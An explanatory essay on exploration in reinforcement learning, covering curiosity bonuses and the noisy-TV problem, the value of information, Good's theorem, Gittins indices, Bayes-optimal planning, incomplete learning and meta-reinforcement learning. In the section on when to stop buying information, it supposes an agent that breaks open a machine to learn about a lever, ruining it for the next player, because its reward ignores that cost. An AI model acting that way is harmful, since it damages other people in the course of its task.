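# Exploration that seeks information only for its value to the task

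## Curiosity, information and what it means for a drive to be satisfied

In reinforcement learning, exploration is behaviour that gathers information about an environment the agent does not yet know well. Designers can produce it in two broad ways. They can add a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning, whether or not any of it helps with the task. Or they can leave the reward unchanged and have the agent value an observation only for the task return it expects to gain by acting with that observation rather than without it. Part of the appeal of the second design is that exploration should stop on its own once nothing the agent could find out would change what it does, because the agent then has no reason to give up reward for more knowledge. Whether it does stop depends on the agent's horizon, goals and initial beliefs, and on what it means for a drive to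 be satisfied.

### The learner's problem

A reinforcement learner acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions given what it has seen so far. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards up to some horizon. The horizon can be a deadline or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

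The simplest setting is the bandit, a row of levers with unknown payoffs in which pulling one lever has no effect on the results of later pulls. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses a table of biased coins instead of levers. In a Markov decision process, an action can affect which states the agent reaches later. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor. A maze is an example, with the agent's position as the state.

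An agent that knew all these numbers would only have to plan, but a learner doesn't know them and sees only the results of its own actions. If it always takes the action that has looked best so far, unlucky early results from a good lever can make it abandon that lever permanently. The crudest remedy is to act at random now and then. That is enough in some environments, but Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it tends to leave agents stuck when rewards are sparse and transitions are noisy.

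In a simple example, an agent chooses between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent knows this. Lever B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. It is either a good lever, which gives 1 on 80% of pulls, or a bad one, which gives 1 on 20%. The agent's prior, its probabilities before seeing any data, is 50% for each. The agent pulls B once and gets 1, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability that B is good is 0.8. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty in a distribution in bits. The pull reduced it from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. A reward of 0 would have reduced it by the same amount, because the posterior probability that B is good would have been 0.2. The information gain of the pull, which is the expected fall in entropy, is therefore 0.28 bits.

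Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If B is good, each pull of A has a regret of 0.2; if B is bad, each pull of B has a regret of 0.4. Averaged over the prior, the first pull has an expected regret of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so A looks better. But an agent that considers only this immediate regret pulls A forever and never learns whether B is good. Trying B once gives up 0.1 of expected reward on that pull. If B gives a reward, its expected reward per pull rises to 0.68 and the agent should stay with it; if not, it falls to 0.32 and the agent should return to A. With four pulls left, starting with B gives a higher expected total than staying with A. With three left, it gives slightly less, 1.796 compared with 1.8.

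### Paying for novelty, surprise and learning

Few agents calculate information's value to the task. More commonly, an agent maximises r + ηb, where r is the task reward, b is an added bonus and η is the bonus's weight.

One way to reward exploration is to count visits. The bonus for an action in a state is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there, because statistical uncertainty shrinks at that rate. Large worlds rarely repeat a state exactly, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives a "pseudo-count" from a model of how familiar a screen looks. Its agent got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. The paper also draws on Kolter and Ng's result that a bonus that fades as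 fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

Prediction error measures surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the results of its actions, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. A variant, usually called learning progress, rewards the agent for the fall in error from one observation to the next.

Information gain is the quantity from the lever example, used as a reward. The more an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, the larger the reward.

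Of these, prediction error has the best-known defect, which is that it keeps rewarding the agent for random outcomes that it cannot learn to predict. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures whenever the agent presses a button, and surprise is measured as −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the picture. A perfect model gives each picture a probability of 1 in 1,000, so each press yields about 10 bits of surprise, even after a million presses. A corridor that the agent knows yields none, so under the bonus alone the best policy is to press the button forever. More training does not help, because even under a perfect model the expected bonus equals the entropy of the transition (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*).

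They also tested agents in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward in the farthest one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action to change its channel slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually collected the reward consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a worse result from a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells display random pixels. After 35,000 steps, a learner rewarded for raw prediction error had an average error of 7.1 on the learnable cells, compared with 2.3 for a learner that moved at random.

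*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991 with both the bonus for prediction error and the discovery that it rewards agents for watching noise. His first fix was to reward learning progress instead. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) offers another fix, using the example of leaves moving in a breeze to argue that the agent should predict only those features of the scene that it can affect or that can affect it. This fails when the agent has a remote control for a noisy TV, because its own actions then cause the noise.

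Information gain does better in principle. Watching static teaches an agent nothing about how the world works, and Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that an agent seeking information gain does not count noise as information. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, placed a noise source next to the starting square of a small grid. Agents rewarded for improbable observations stayed and watched it, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored the grid normally. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain bonus goes to zero as data accumulate, provided that the prior does not rule out the true environment and the posterior converges on it. In practice, information gain remains hard to estimate efficiently on difficult tasks, according to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation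 in reinforcement learning* (2022).

An agent that seeks information gain can neglect its task even if it estimates that gain perfectly. It would have every reason to keep watching an endless documentary about beetles, as long as the content was true and learnable. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of curiosity, and quote Ronald Howard's remark from 1966 that losing one's fortune on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. The problem is worse when exploration is dangerous. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested agents on a grid with slippery ice beside deadly lava. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept dying because it went back to the ice to refine its predictions of how it would slip.

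### Information as a means

Task-driven exploration values information only for how much it helps with the task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information as how much an optimal learner's observations raise the return it can expect, compared with what it could expect from its initial beliefs. By this measure, watching television may give the agent more information without adding any value. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves less to search. Lidayan and colleagues regard curiosity bonuses as rough signals of this value, which help when new things are useful to the task and mislead when they are not. This is consistent with the successes of curiosity bonuses as well as their failures. In the experiments of Burda and colleagues, purely curious agents that never saw the score still beat random play in 70 to 75% of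 Atari games, probably because people design games so that new things are worth reaching.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, that a capable agent does not need a curiosity bonus. In their view, the useful part of curiosity is acquiring valuable information, and an agent can do that by estimating what the information is worth. Adding delight in discovery would not help an agent that already makes such estimates, just as a drug that made opening car doors blissful would not help people who already open them to get into their cars. They therefore reject the hope that a superintelligent AI would have to develop a human-like love of discovery to learn what it needs, which they say rests on a false dilemma between delighting in discovery and being indifferent to the unknown.

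The obvious objection is that this kind of exploration would miss discoveries whose value nobody could have calculated, such as treasure found by poking at an odd patch of dirt for no reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the urge to poke is evolution's summary of which oddities tended to be worth investigating in the past. Another kind of mind could study the same record, form the general idea of information that turns out useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort to look for it. This seems right, but such an agent's exploration is only as good as its beliefs about which kinds of question tend to be worth pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a superintelligence would most likely explore by calculation, and they allow that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

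### Three senses of "satiable"

A drive for information can be satisfied in the sense that the total left to learn is finite. There is exactly one bit to learn about lever B. The expected information gains from observing B cannot add up to more than this initial entropy, so at most ten observations can each have an expected gain of a tenth of a bit or more. But if B's chance of paying could be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of bits would specify it exactly, and Lu and colleagues note that the entropy of a realistic environment is typically infinite or too large to be a useful limit. They recommend giving the agent a learning target, which is a smaller quantity to find out. For example, the answer to "Which of these two levers is better?" never contains more than one bit.

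It can also mean that *the value of learning more falls to zero*. Suppose the agent knows that B's chance of paying lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It is missing infinitely many bits about the exact chance, but none of them has any value, because B beats A's 0.6 anywhere in that range. In the game with three pulls and the original lever B, only one bit is missing, but that bit has value.

Or it can mean that *the agent stops giving up reward to get information*, which is satiation proper. In the same three-pull game, what the agent would learn from trying B is worth 0.096 in later reward, but trying B means giving up 0.1 now, so the agent doesn't try it. It is satiated even though it is still ignorant and the knowledge still has value. The television watcher, by contrast, keeps giving up time and reward for something of no use to the task. A satiated agent can still learn from whatever its ordinary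 work happens to reveal.

A fading bonus does not guarantee that an agent will stop exploring. In one run, Aslanides's information-gain agent was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every reachable square. After n visits to an empty square, it believed the square was empty with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which never reaches 1, so there was always something left to learn. With no task reward to compete with the bonus, the agent kept seeking information, however little remained.

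Agents that maximise task return under their prior can have the opposite problem of exploring too little. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on an adequate weed, with a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush is better. If it discounts the future steeply enough, its best choice is to eat the weed and never look at the bush. Aslanides reports a more general theorem, due to Laurent Orseau, for agents that consider every computable environment. Such an agent eventually judges that the expected payoff of exploring further doesn't justify doing so, and in some environments its policy then remains suboptimal forever. Agents of this kind can also explore for a very long time before stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cheesecake-loving superintelligence that uses up a whole galaxy on experiments before it settles on a recipe.

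## How much a piece of information is worth to a decision

An agent that seeks information only to help with its task needs to know what an observation is worth before making it. The usual measure of this value is the expected payoff of observing first and then acting on the posterior, minus the expected payoff of acting now on the prior.

Write p(s) for the agent's probability that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in that state. With beliefs p, the most the agent can expect is

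V(p) = max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

Suppose that an observation has result e with probability P(e), and that this result would change the agent's beliefs to p_e. Then

value of information = Σ_e P(e) V(p_e) − V(p).

The payoff can be a single reward or the whole return from then on. Entropy does not appear in the formula. The value always depends on the agent's prior and the decision it faces, so the same frost warning can be worth a lot to a fruit grower and nothing to a miner.

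Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sample information in a 1961 textbook, and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent of this kind never expects to lose by taking free evidence. A. J. Ayer had asked why a probability based on more evidence is any better, if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. Good answered that it leads to choices with a higher expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in unpublished notes before that.

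### Why free information never lowers the expected payoff

The proof is short. Let a* be the best action under the prior. After any result e the agent can still take a*, so the best action at that point is at least as good as a*:

V(p_e) ≥ Σ_s p_e(s) u(a*, s).

We average both sides over the possible results. The posteriors average to the prior, so the right side becomes the expected payoff of a* under the prior, which is V(p). The left side becomes the expected payoff of looking first. The left side minus the right is the value of the information, and it cannot be negative.

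If a* is still a best action after every possible result, the two sides are equal and the observation is worth nothing, however many bits it carries. If some possible result would make another action strictly better, the value is positive. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) define the "confidence set" as the beliefs at which every action that was optimal under the prior remains optimal. They prove that information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving the agent's beliefs outside that set.

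There is also a ceiling. No observation can beat learning the state itself and taking the best action for it, so no observation is worth more than

Σ_s p(s) max_a u(a, s) − V(p),

which is the value of perfect information. An agent can therefore work out, before it has observed anything, the most it should ever give up in order to learn.

The guarantee covers only expected payoffs, and true information can still make an agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person plans to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go, and if the day is windy they get 6 instead of 8. It still made sense to find out,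 because learning whether it is raining gains 6 on a sunny day, loses 2 on a windy day and changes nothing on a rainy one, for an average gain of 4/3.

That average uses the person's own prior. In a place where the sun never shines, looking would leave people with this prior worse off on average, so the theorem is reassuring only for an agent whose model is roughly correct.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out other assumptions in the proof. The test must not change what it tests, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does. The agent must also expect to update correctly and then act on the result. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act would indicate about the world. A follower of that theory may refuse a free look inside a box because looking would lead to a choice that is itself a bad sign about the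 contents. The proof also covers only a single agent. A poker player who has seen everyone's cards may be worse off if the others know it and stop betting.

### Two levers

An agent chooses between a new pair of levers. Lever A pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the agent knows this. Lever B pays 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. The agent's prior is 0.2 for good and 0.8 for bad, so B's expected reward per pull is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, and the agent prefers A. It would switch only if its probability that B is good rose above 1/2.

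With perfect information, the agent would know whether lever B is good. There is a 0.2 probability that it is, in which case the agent would collect 0.75 per pull from B instead of 0.5 from A. Otherwise it would stay with A. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per later pull.

Suppose instead that the agent can watch one free pull of B before it settles on a lever. A success, which has probability 0.35, raises the probability that B is good from 0.2 to 3/7 and B's expected reward to 0.464. A failure lowers the expected reward to 0.288. Both figures are below A's expected reward of 0.5, so the agent pulls A whatever happens, and the free pull is worth exactly 0. It still has an information gain of 0.12 bits, about a sixth of the agent's initial uncertainty about B, so an agent with a bonus for information gain would give up some reward to see it.

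Two free trials of B are worth something because two successes would make the agent switch to B. This happens with probability 0.2 × 9/16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.1625. Two successes raise the probability that B is good to 9/13 and its expected reward to 0.596, so the agent expects to gain about 0.096 on each later pull. After any other result, it stays with A. The value of the trials is the gain multiplied by its probability, which is exactly 1/64, or about 0.016, per later pull.

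The table gives the value of larger numbers of free trials, if the agent sees them all before choosing a lever for good.

| Free trials of B | Value per later pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.0180 |
| 4 | 0.0268 |
| 6 | 0.0340 |
| 10 | 0.0421 |
| Perfect information | 0.05 |

The steps are uneven because each success multiplies the odds that B is good by 3 and each failure divides them by 3. The odds start at 1 to 4, so the agent switches only if successes outnumber failures by at least two. After three trials the lead can be one or three but not two, so the third trial adds very little.

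These figures are per pull because the same facts about B are relevant to every later choice. With 100 later pulls, two free trials are worth about 1.6 and perfect information is worth 5. The 2026 paper *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* covers the general case, in which an agent faces one more decision in addition to its existing ones.

A trial's value also depends on what else the agent will see. The first trial is worth nothing alone, but it adds 1/64 per later pull if another free trial is coming anyway. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (2023), Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues tested this kind of dependence with 156 students, who had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, knowing that 60 of its 100 balls matched its colour. They got four free draws and could buy up to five more.

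Suppose a student has seen all four free draws, three red and one blue. Two more draws can at most produce a tie, so the student should buy at least three or none. Another student has seen two red draws and knows that two free ones are still to come. This student has the same beliefs about the jar, but a single extra draw can change their guess. As predicted, students whose evidence leaned one way bought more draws when free ones were still to come. When the evidence was evenly balanced, expecting free draws made them buy fewer.

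### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates it with a number θ that measures how much information the agent gets, where θ = 0 means none. The original theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and possible results, and that the probability of each result in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from 0. It also assumes that the agent's best action changes continuously with θ, starting from an action that is the same whatever the result. Under these conditions, the value of information has a slope of zero at θ = 0.

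A very small amount of this kind of information is worth almost nothing because the agent starts from an action that is already optimal, so adjusting it slightly gains nothing to first order. The probabilities of the results also change, but they always sum to 1, so the changes cancel out as long as the agent takes nearly the same action after every result. If more information is worth something, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range. As a result, buyers take a substantial amount of this kind of information or none, whereas most goods have diminishing returns from the start, and people buy a little when the price is high and more when it is low.

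The size of the effect depends on the actions available. With a few separate actions, such as pulling one of two levers, the same action stays best over a range of beliefs, and an observation too weak to move the agent out of that range is worth exactly zero. But a firm setting a price can respond to any change in its beliefs, however small. De Lara and Gossner show that in smooth problems like this, the value of information grows roughly with the square of the change in beliefs, so weak evidence has a very small but positive value.

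The conditions can fail, most simply when the agent is undecided at the start. If the agent's prior that B is good were 1/2, the two levers would look equally attractive and one free trial would break the tie. That trial would be worth 1/16 per later pull, four times what two trials are worth under the original prior. The conditions also fail if a small amount of information can include decisive evidence, such as a rare result that is possible in only one state and therefore reveals that state with certainty.

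Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that how the value of information grows with its amount depends on how one measures that amount. He measures it by how far, on average, the posterior ends up from the prior; the expected fall in entropy is one such measure. He also assumes the agent gets the most useful observation of each size. Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information never rises as the amount grows, and it is positive even for the first small amount.

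In the lever example, suppose that someone offers to tell the agent the truth about B with probability 0.17 and otherwise to say nothing. The offer has an information gain of 0.12 bits, the same as one trial of B, but it is worth 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085 per later pull. The trial is worth nothing because it always changes the agent's beliefs somewhat but never enough to change its choice. The offer usually leaves those beliefs unchanged, but it occasionally settles the truth about B, which can change the choice.

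Whitmeyer's argument seems right for an agent that can design its own observations, but most learners can't. An agent considering lever B can't choose an observation with a 17% chance of revealing the truth, because it learns only what a pull reveals. Whitmeyer also shows that small amounts of information are worthless at almost every prior if the agent instead gets the least useful observation of each size and has finitely many actions worth considering. Chade and Schlee prove that if even a small amount of information has a positive marginal cost, no increasing change of scale gets rid of the problem. Whitmeyer avoids it by changing which observations the agent can have.

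### When to stop buying

The stopping rule is to gather information only while its value exceeds what the agent gives up to get it. In a bandit, the agent usually gives up reward. Each trial of B uses a pull that could have gone to A, which loses 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 in expectation. An agent that commits to two trials gives up 0.30 and gains 1/64 on every later pull, so the trials are worthwhile if at least 20 pulls remain afterwards. The agent could do better by dropping B after a first failure.

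The agent has to apply the rule to whole plans for gathering information. If it considers only whether the next pull alone would improve its choice, it never tries B, even with a million pulls left.

The rule also counts only the costs that the reward includes. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is explicit, the agent can weigh it against the benefit of a better choice. But the agent's reward can omit a cost that is obvious to everyone else. Suppose the agent can find out what kind of lever B is by breaking open the machine, which ruins it for the next player. If the reward counts only the agent's own winnings, and breaking the machine does not reduce them, the agent treats the information as free. The information is worth 0.05 per later pull, so the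 agent breaks the machine even if it has only one pull left.

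## Planning every question in advance: Bayes-optimal exploration

An agent that compares whole plans for gathering information must account for being able to carry on, switch or stop after every result, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of pulls left. The standard way to find the best plan is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state, which turns learning into ordinary planning.

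### Beliefs as part of the state

In the last example, one pull of B moves the agent's probability that B is good from 0.2 to either 3/7 or 1/13. The agent can't tell which it will be, but it knows how likely each result is and exactly what it would believe afterwards. It can therefore plan over its future beliefs as it would plan over the states of any environment with known transition probabilities.

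A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process extends this idea to any environment. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds one as follows:

1. The state becomes a pair (s, b). Here s is the ordinary state, such as a position in a maze, and b is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and rewards.
2. The reward for an action is its expected reward under b.
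3. The probability of each next state is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by b.
4. After each observation, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′.

The agent doesn't know the real environment, but it knows every number in this enlarged process, because they all follow from its prior. It can therefore solve the process with a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up:

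V(s, b) = max_a Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, a, b) [ r + γ V(s′, b′) ].

The Bayes-optimal policy is to take the maximising action in every situation. No other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's prior.

The equation contains no curiosity bonus, and the levers show why it doesn't need one. Let p be the probability that B is good and m(p) the expected reward from pulling B. Pulling A gives 0.5 and leaves p as it was. Pulling B gives m(p) on average and moves the probability up to p⁺ after a success or down to p⁻ after a failure. Pulling B is therefore better when

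γ [ m(p) V(p⁺) + (1 − m(p)) V(p⁻) − V(p) ] > 0.5 − m(p).

The right side is the reward the agent gives up on this pull. The expression in square brackets is the value of information, where V is now the whole remaining return. The Bellman equation already includes this value, so adding a bonus would count it twice. Television static and the beetle documentary add nothing to the left side, because nothing the agent could learn from them changes V.

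### The break-even point

In a simple plan for the two levers, the agent tries B, returns to A permanently at the first failure, and settles on B after two successes.

The first pull of B lowers expected reward by 0.15. If it succeeds, which has probability 0.35, the agent pulls B again. This second pull lowers expected reward by only 0.036 because B now looks better. The plan's expected loss is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.036 = 0.1625. As before, the chance of finding two successes adds 1/64 to the expected reward of each later pull, so the agent recovers this loss after 0.1625 × 64 = 10.4 further pulls. The plan is worth starting if the agent has at least 13 pulls in all, compared with 22 for an agent that commits to both trials in advance.

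The Bellman equation gives an even better plan. The agent works backwards from the last pull, finding the best action for every belief it could hold at that point, then does the same for the pull before, and so on. For these levers, B is worth trying only if at least ten pulls remain.

The simple plan can settle on the wrong lever. If B is the better lever, its first two pulls both succeed with probability 9/16, so the agent abandons it with probability 7/16. The agent then loses 0.25 on every later pull and can never correct the mistake, because pulling A gives no information about B. If B is bad, the plan still settles on it with probability 1/16. A Bayes-optimal agent with enough pulls left would discover this second mistake, because it keeps seeing B's results and can still switch to A.

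### The Gittins index

Working backwards becomes laborious with many levers, because the agent must consider every combination of beliefs about them. Peter Whittle, a mathematician who worked on the problem, said it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it on Germany as intellectual sabotage. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, collects several such remarks.

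John Gittins found in the 1970s that an agent with discounted rewards can consider each lever separately. For each one, the agent finds the smallest guaranteed reward that would make the lever not worth trying. This amount is the lever's Gittins index, and the optimal policy is always to pull the lever with the highest index.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the idea with a search problem. An agent holds a prize of 10 and can open two boxes to look for a better one, but it can keep only one prize. Opening each box costs 1. Box 1 has a 1/2 chance of containing a prize of 14, and box 2 has a 1/5 chance of containing a prize of 18. Otherwise the box is empty. A box's index G is the value of the prize in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For box 1, (14 − G)/2 = 1, so G = 12. For box 2, (18 − G)/5 = 1, so G = 13.

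The agent should therefore open box 2 first. If it finds 18, it stops, because 18 is more than box 1's index of 12. Otherwise it holds only 10, so it opens box 1. This earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for opening box 1 first, even though box 1 would be the better choice if the agent could open only one. The index also determines exactly when the agent is satiated: when the prize it holds is worth more than the index of every closed box.

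A lever's index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of pulls that the agent can achieve by choosing when to quit, with both counted up to that point. With γ = 0.99, lever B starts with an index of 0.698, although its expected reward per pull is only 0.35. The index is higher because the agent can keep pulling B if the results are good and quit if they aren't. One failure lowers the index to 0.620, still above A's guaranteed 0.5, so the agent tries B again. A second failure lowers it to 0.494, and the agent goes back to A.

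Each success cancels one failure in the odds, so the agent's decision depends only on the number of failures minus the number of successes. The table shows the Bayes-optimal policy at different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Index of B at the start | Lead of failures at which the agent quits B | Chance of leaving a good B for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.444 | Never tries B | 100% |
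| 0.9 | 0.508 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.698 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 0.999 | 0.744 | 5 | 0.4% |

If B is good, failures get ahead by k at some point with probability (1/3)^k, which gives the last column. If B is bad, failures are certain to get ahead by k eventually, after 2k pulls on average. The most patient agent in the table therefore wastes about ten pulls on a bad lever, but it almost never misses a good one.

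The index is optimal only if the options are independent and each option stays unchanged while the agent is using another. Scully and Terenin quote the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore, who calls this the "miraculous case". If a result from one option is also evidence about another, the index policy may still do well, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

### Stopping before the truth is known

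Economists call the outcome in the last column of the table incomplete learning. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price and can charge one of a few prices. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he asked whether a seller who prices optimally is certain to learn demand completely. In general the answer is no, because a seller who discounts the future can settle on the wrong price and have no reason to try another.

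According to *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997), Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1992 that whenever an optimal discounted policy selects a lever, there is a positive probability that it selects that lever forever after. This holds even if infinitely many levers are left to try.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, considered more general problems. They found that, under broad conditions, the agent's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases.

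An agent can also get stuck when it is free to choose any price. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1 both formulas give 1/2, so whether the customer buys is no evidence for either. A seller who considers only the next customer, and who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, will charge exactly 1. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. Because the seller never learns which formula is right, it keeps charging 1 and loses between 6% and 8% of the achievable revenue on every customer.

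This seller places no value on learning. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who does value learning, but discounts the future, can also fail to learn. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to problems with more unknowns and gives conditions under which learning can still fail if the discount factor is positive but small enough. When the discount factor is close to 1, charging a price near the uninformative one is generally a mistake, and a patient seller jumps from one side of that price to the other.

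These agents have all calculated correctly. In the lever example with γ = 0.99, the agent quits B when it gives B a 1 in 37 chance (2.7%) of being good. That probability is correct, and the agent would expect to lose more reward than it gained by pulling again. For an agent that has to give up reward to learn, satiation therefore comes with occasional permanent error, and the only way to make the error rarer is to explore for longer.

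Learning is complete, however, when the agent doesn't discount or when its actions remain informative. Jacko points out that the results on incomplete learning depend on discounting, and that Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of Gittins's rule leads to complete learning. Harrison and colleagues prove that if the seller always charges prices at which the two demand formulas differ by at least some fixed amount, its beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast.

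In general, an agent keeps learning about an uncertain option only while it keeps using it. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves a version of this for a safe and a risky option. Under certain conditions, the agent learns the truth in the limit if and only if it spends an unlimited amount of time on the risky one. An agent that finds B good and stays with it will become ever more certain that B is good without giving up reward, but to become certain that B is bad, it would have to keep pulling a lever it already believes is worse. Satiation therefore allows complete learning only when the agent's ordinary work reveals the truth.

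### Why agents rarely solve the problem exactly

The Bellman equation is hard to solve because there are so many possible beliefs. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of combined states grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which rules out exact solutions to large problems. Even in a maze of 25 squares, where the agent may know that a square is open, know that it is blocked, or not know which, there are 3²⁵ possible states of knowledge, or about 850 billion. The agent would need a plan for each of them at every position.

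Simple bandits are much easier to solve, because the agent only needs to count the successes and failures of each lever. Jacko says that researchers have overestimated the difficulty, and that most published solutions for two unknown levers stopped at a few hundred pulls or fewer. His program solved problems with about 1,000 pulls in a few minutes on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and could handle up to 4,440 pulls. A Bayes-optimal plan is the best only on average over the prior, so another plan can do better for a particular pair of levers. Jacko found that a cruder rule had lower regret when the true chances of success were 0.1 and 0.3. A bad enough prior can also rule out exploration altogether.

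For larger problems, an agent can limit its search to the most relevant futures. The method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) samples possible environments from the agent's current belief, simulates what would happen in them, and uses the results to build a tree of actions and consequences. With unlimited samples, it converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapts the method to tasks with rules about the order of events.

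### Training an agent to explore

A designer can also avoid planning with explicit beliefs by using meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network with a memory on many tasks from the same family. The network starts each task without knowing its details, and training adjusts the network to raise its total reward over the whole encounter. To do well, it has to seek useful information and remember it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this training leads to nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour, with the family of tasks acting as the prior.

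*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on bandits with two levers, for which the optimal policy can be calculated from Gittins indices. After training on games of 20 pulls, the networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal agent. Their internal states also corresponded closely to the information the optimal agent keeps, and a second network could translate from one to the other. This is good evidence that training can produce Bayes-optimal exploration, but only for problems small enough that the optimal policy can be calculated directly.

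More recently, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained each model across several attempts at the same task, so that what it learned in an early attempt could help in a later one. These agents adapted better to harder and unfamiliar tasks than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents.

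Training can also teach an agent not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used a bandit much like the one with levers A and B, in which one lever always gives a reward that is better than average but not the best. Early in training, the network can't yet use what it discovers, so trying other levers only loses reward. Training therefore discourages exploration, and the network never gets the practice that would make exploring worthwhile.

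In Norman and Clune's experiment, a network trained on total reward earned 56.1 on average. Thompson sampling, a simple rule that draws one possible world at random from the agent's posterior and takes the best action for that world, earned 123.3. Their method earned 127.7. It trains one policy to exploit and another to explore, and rewards the exploring policy for how well the exploiting policy does afterwards. It chooses how long to explore before exploiting only once training is finished. The network that earned 56.1 had the right objective, so an agent can stop exploring far too early simply because its training went wrong.

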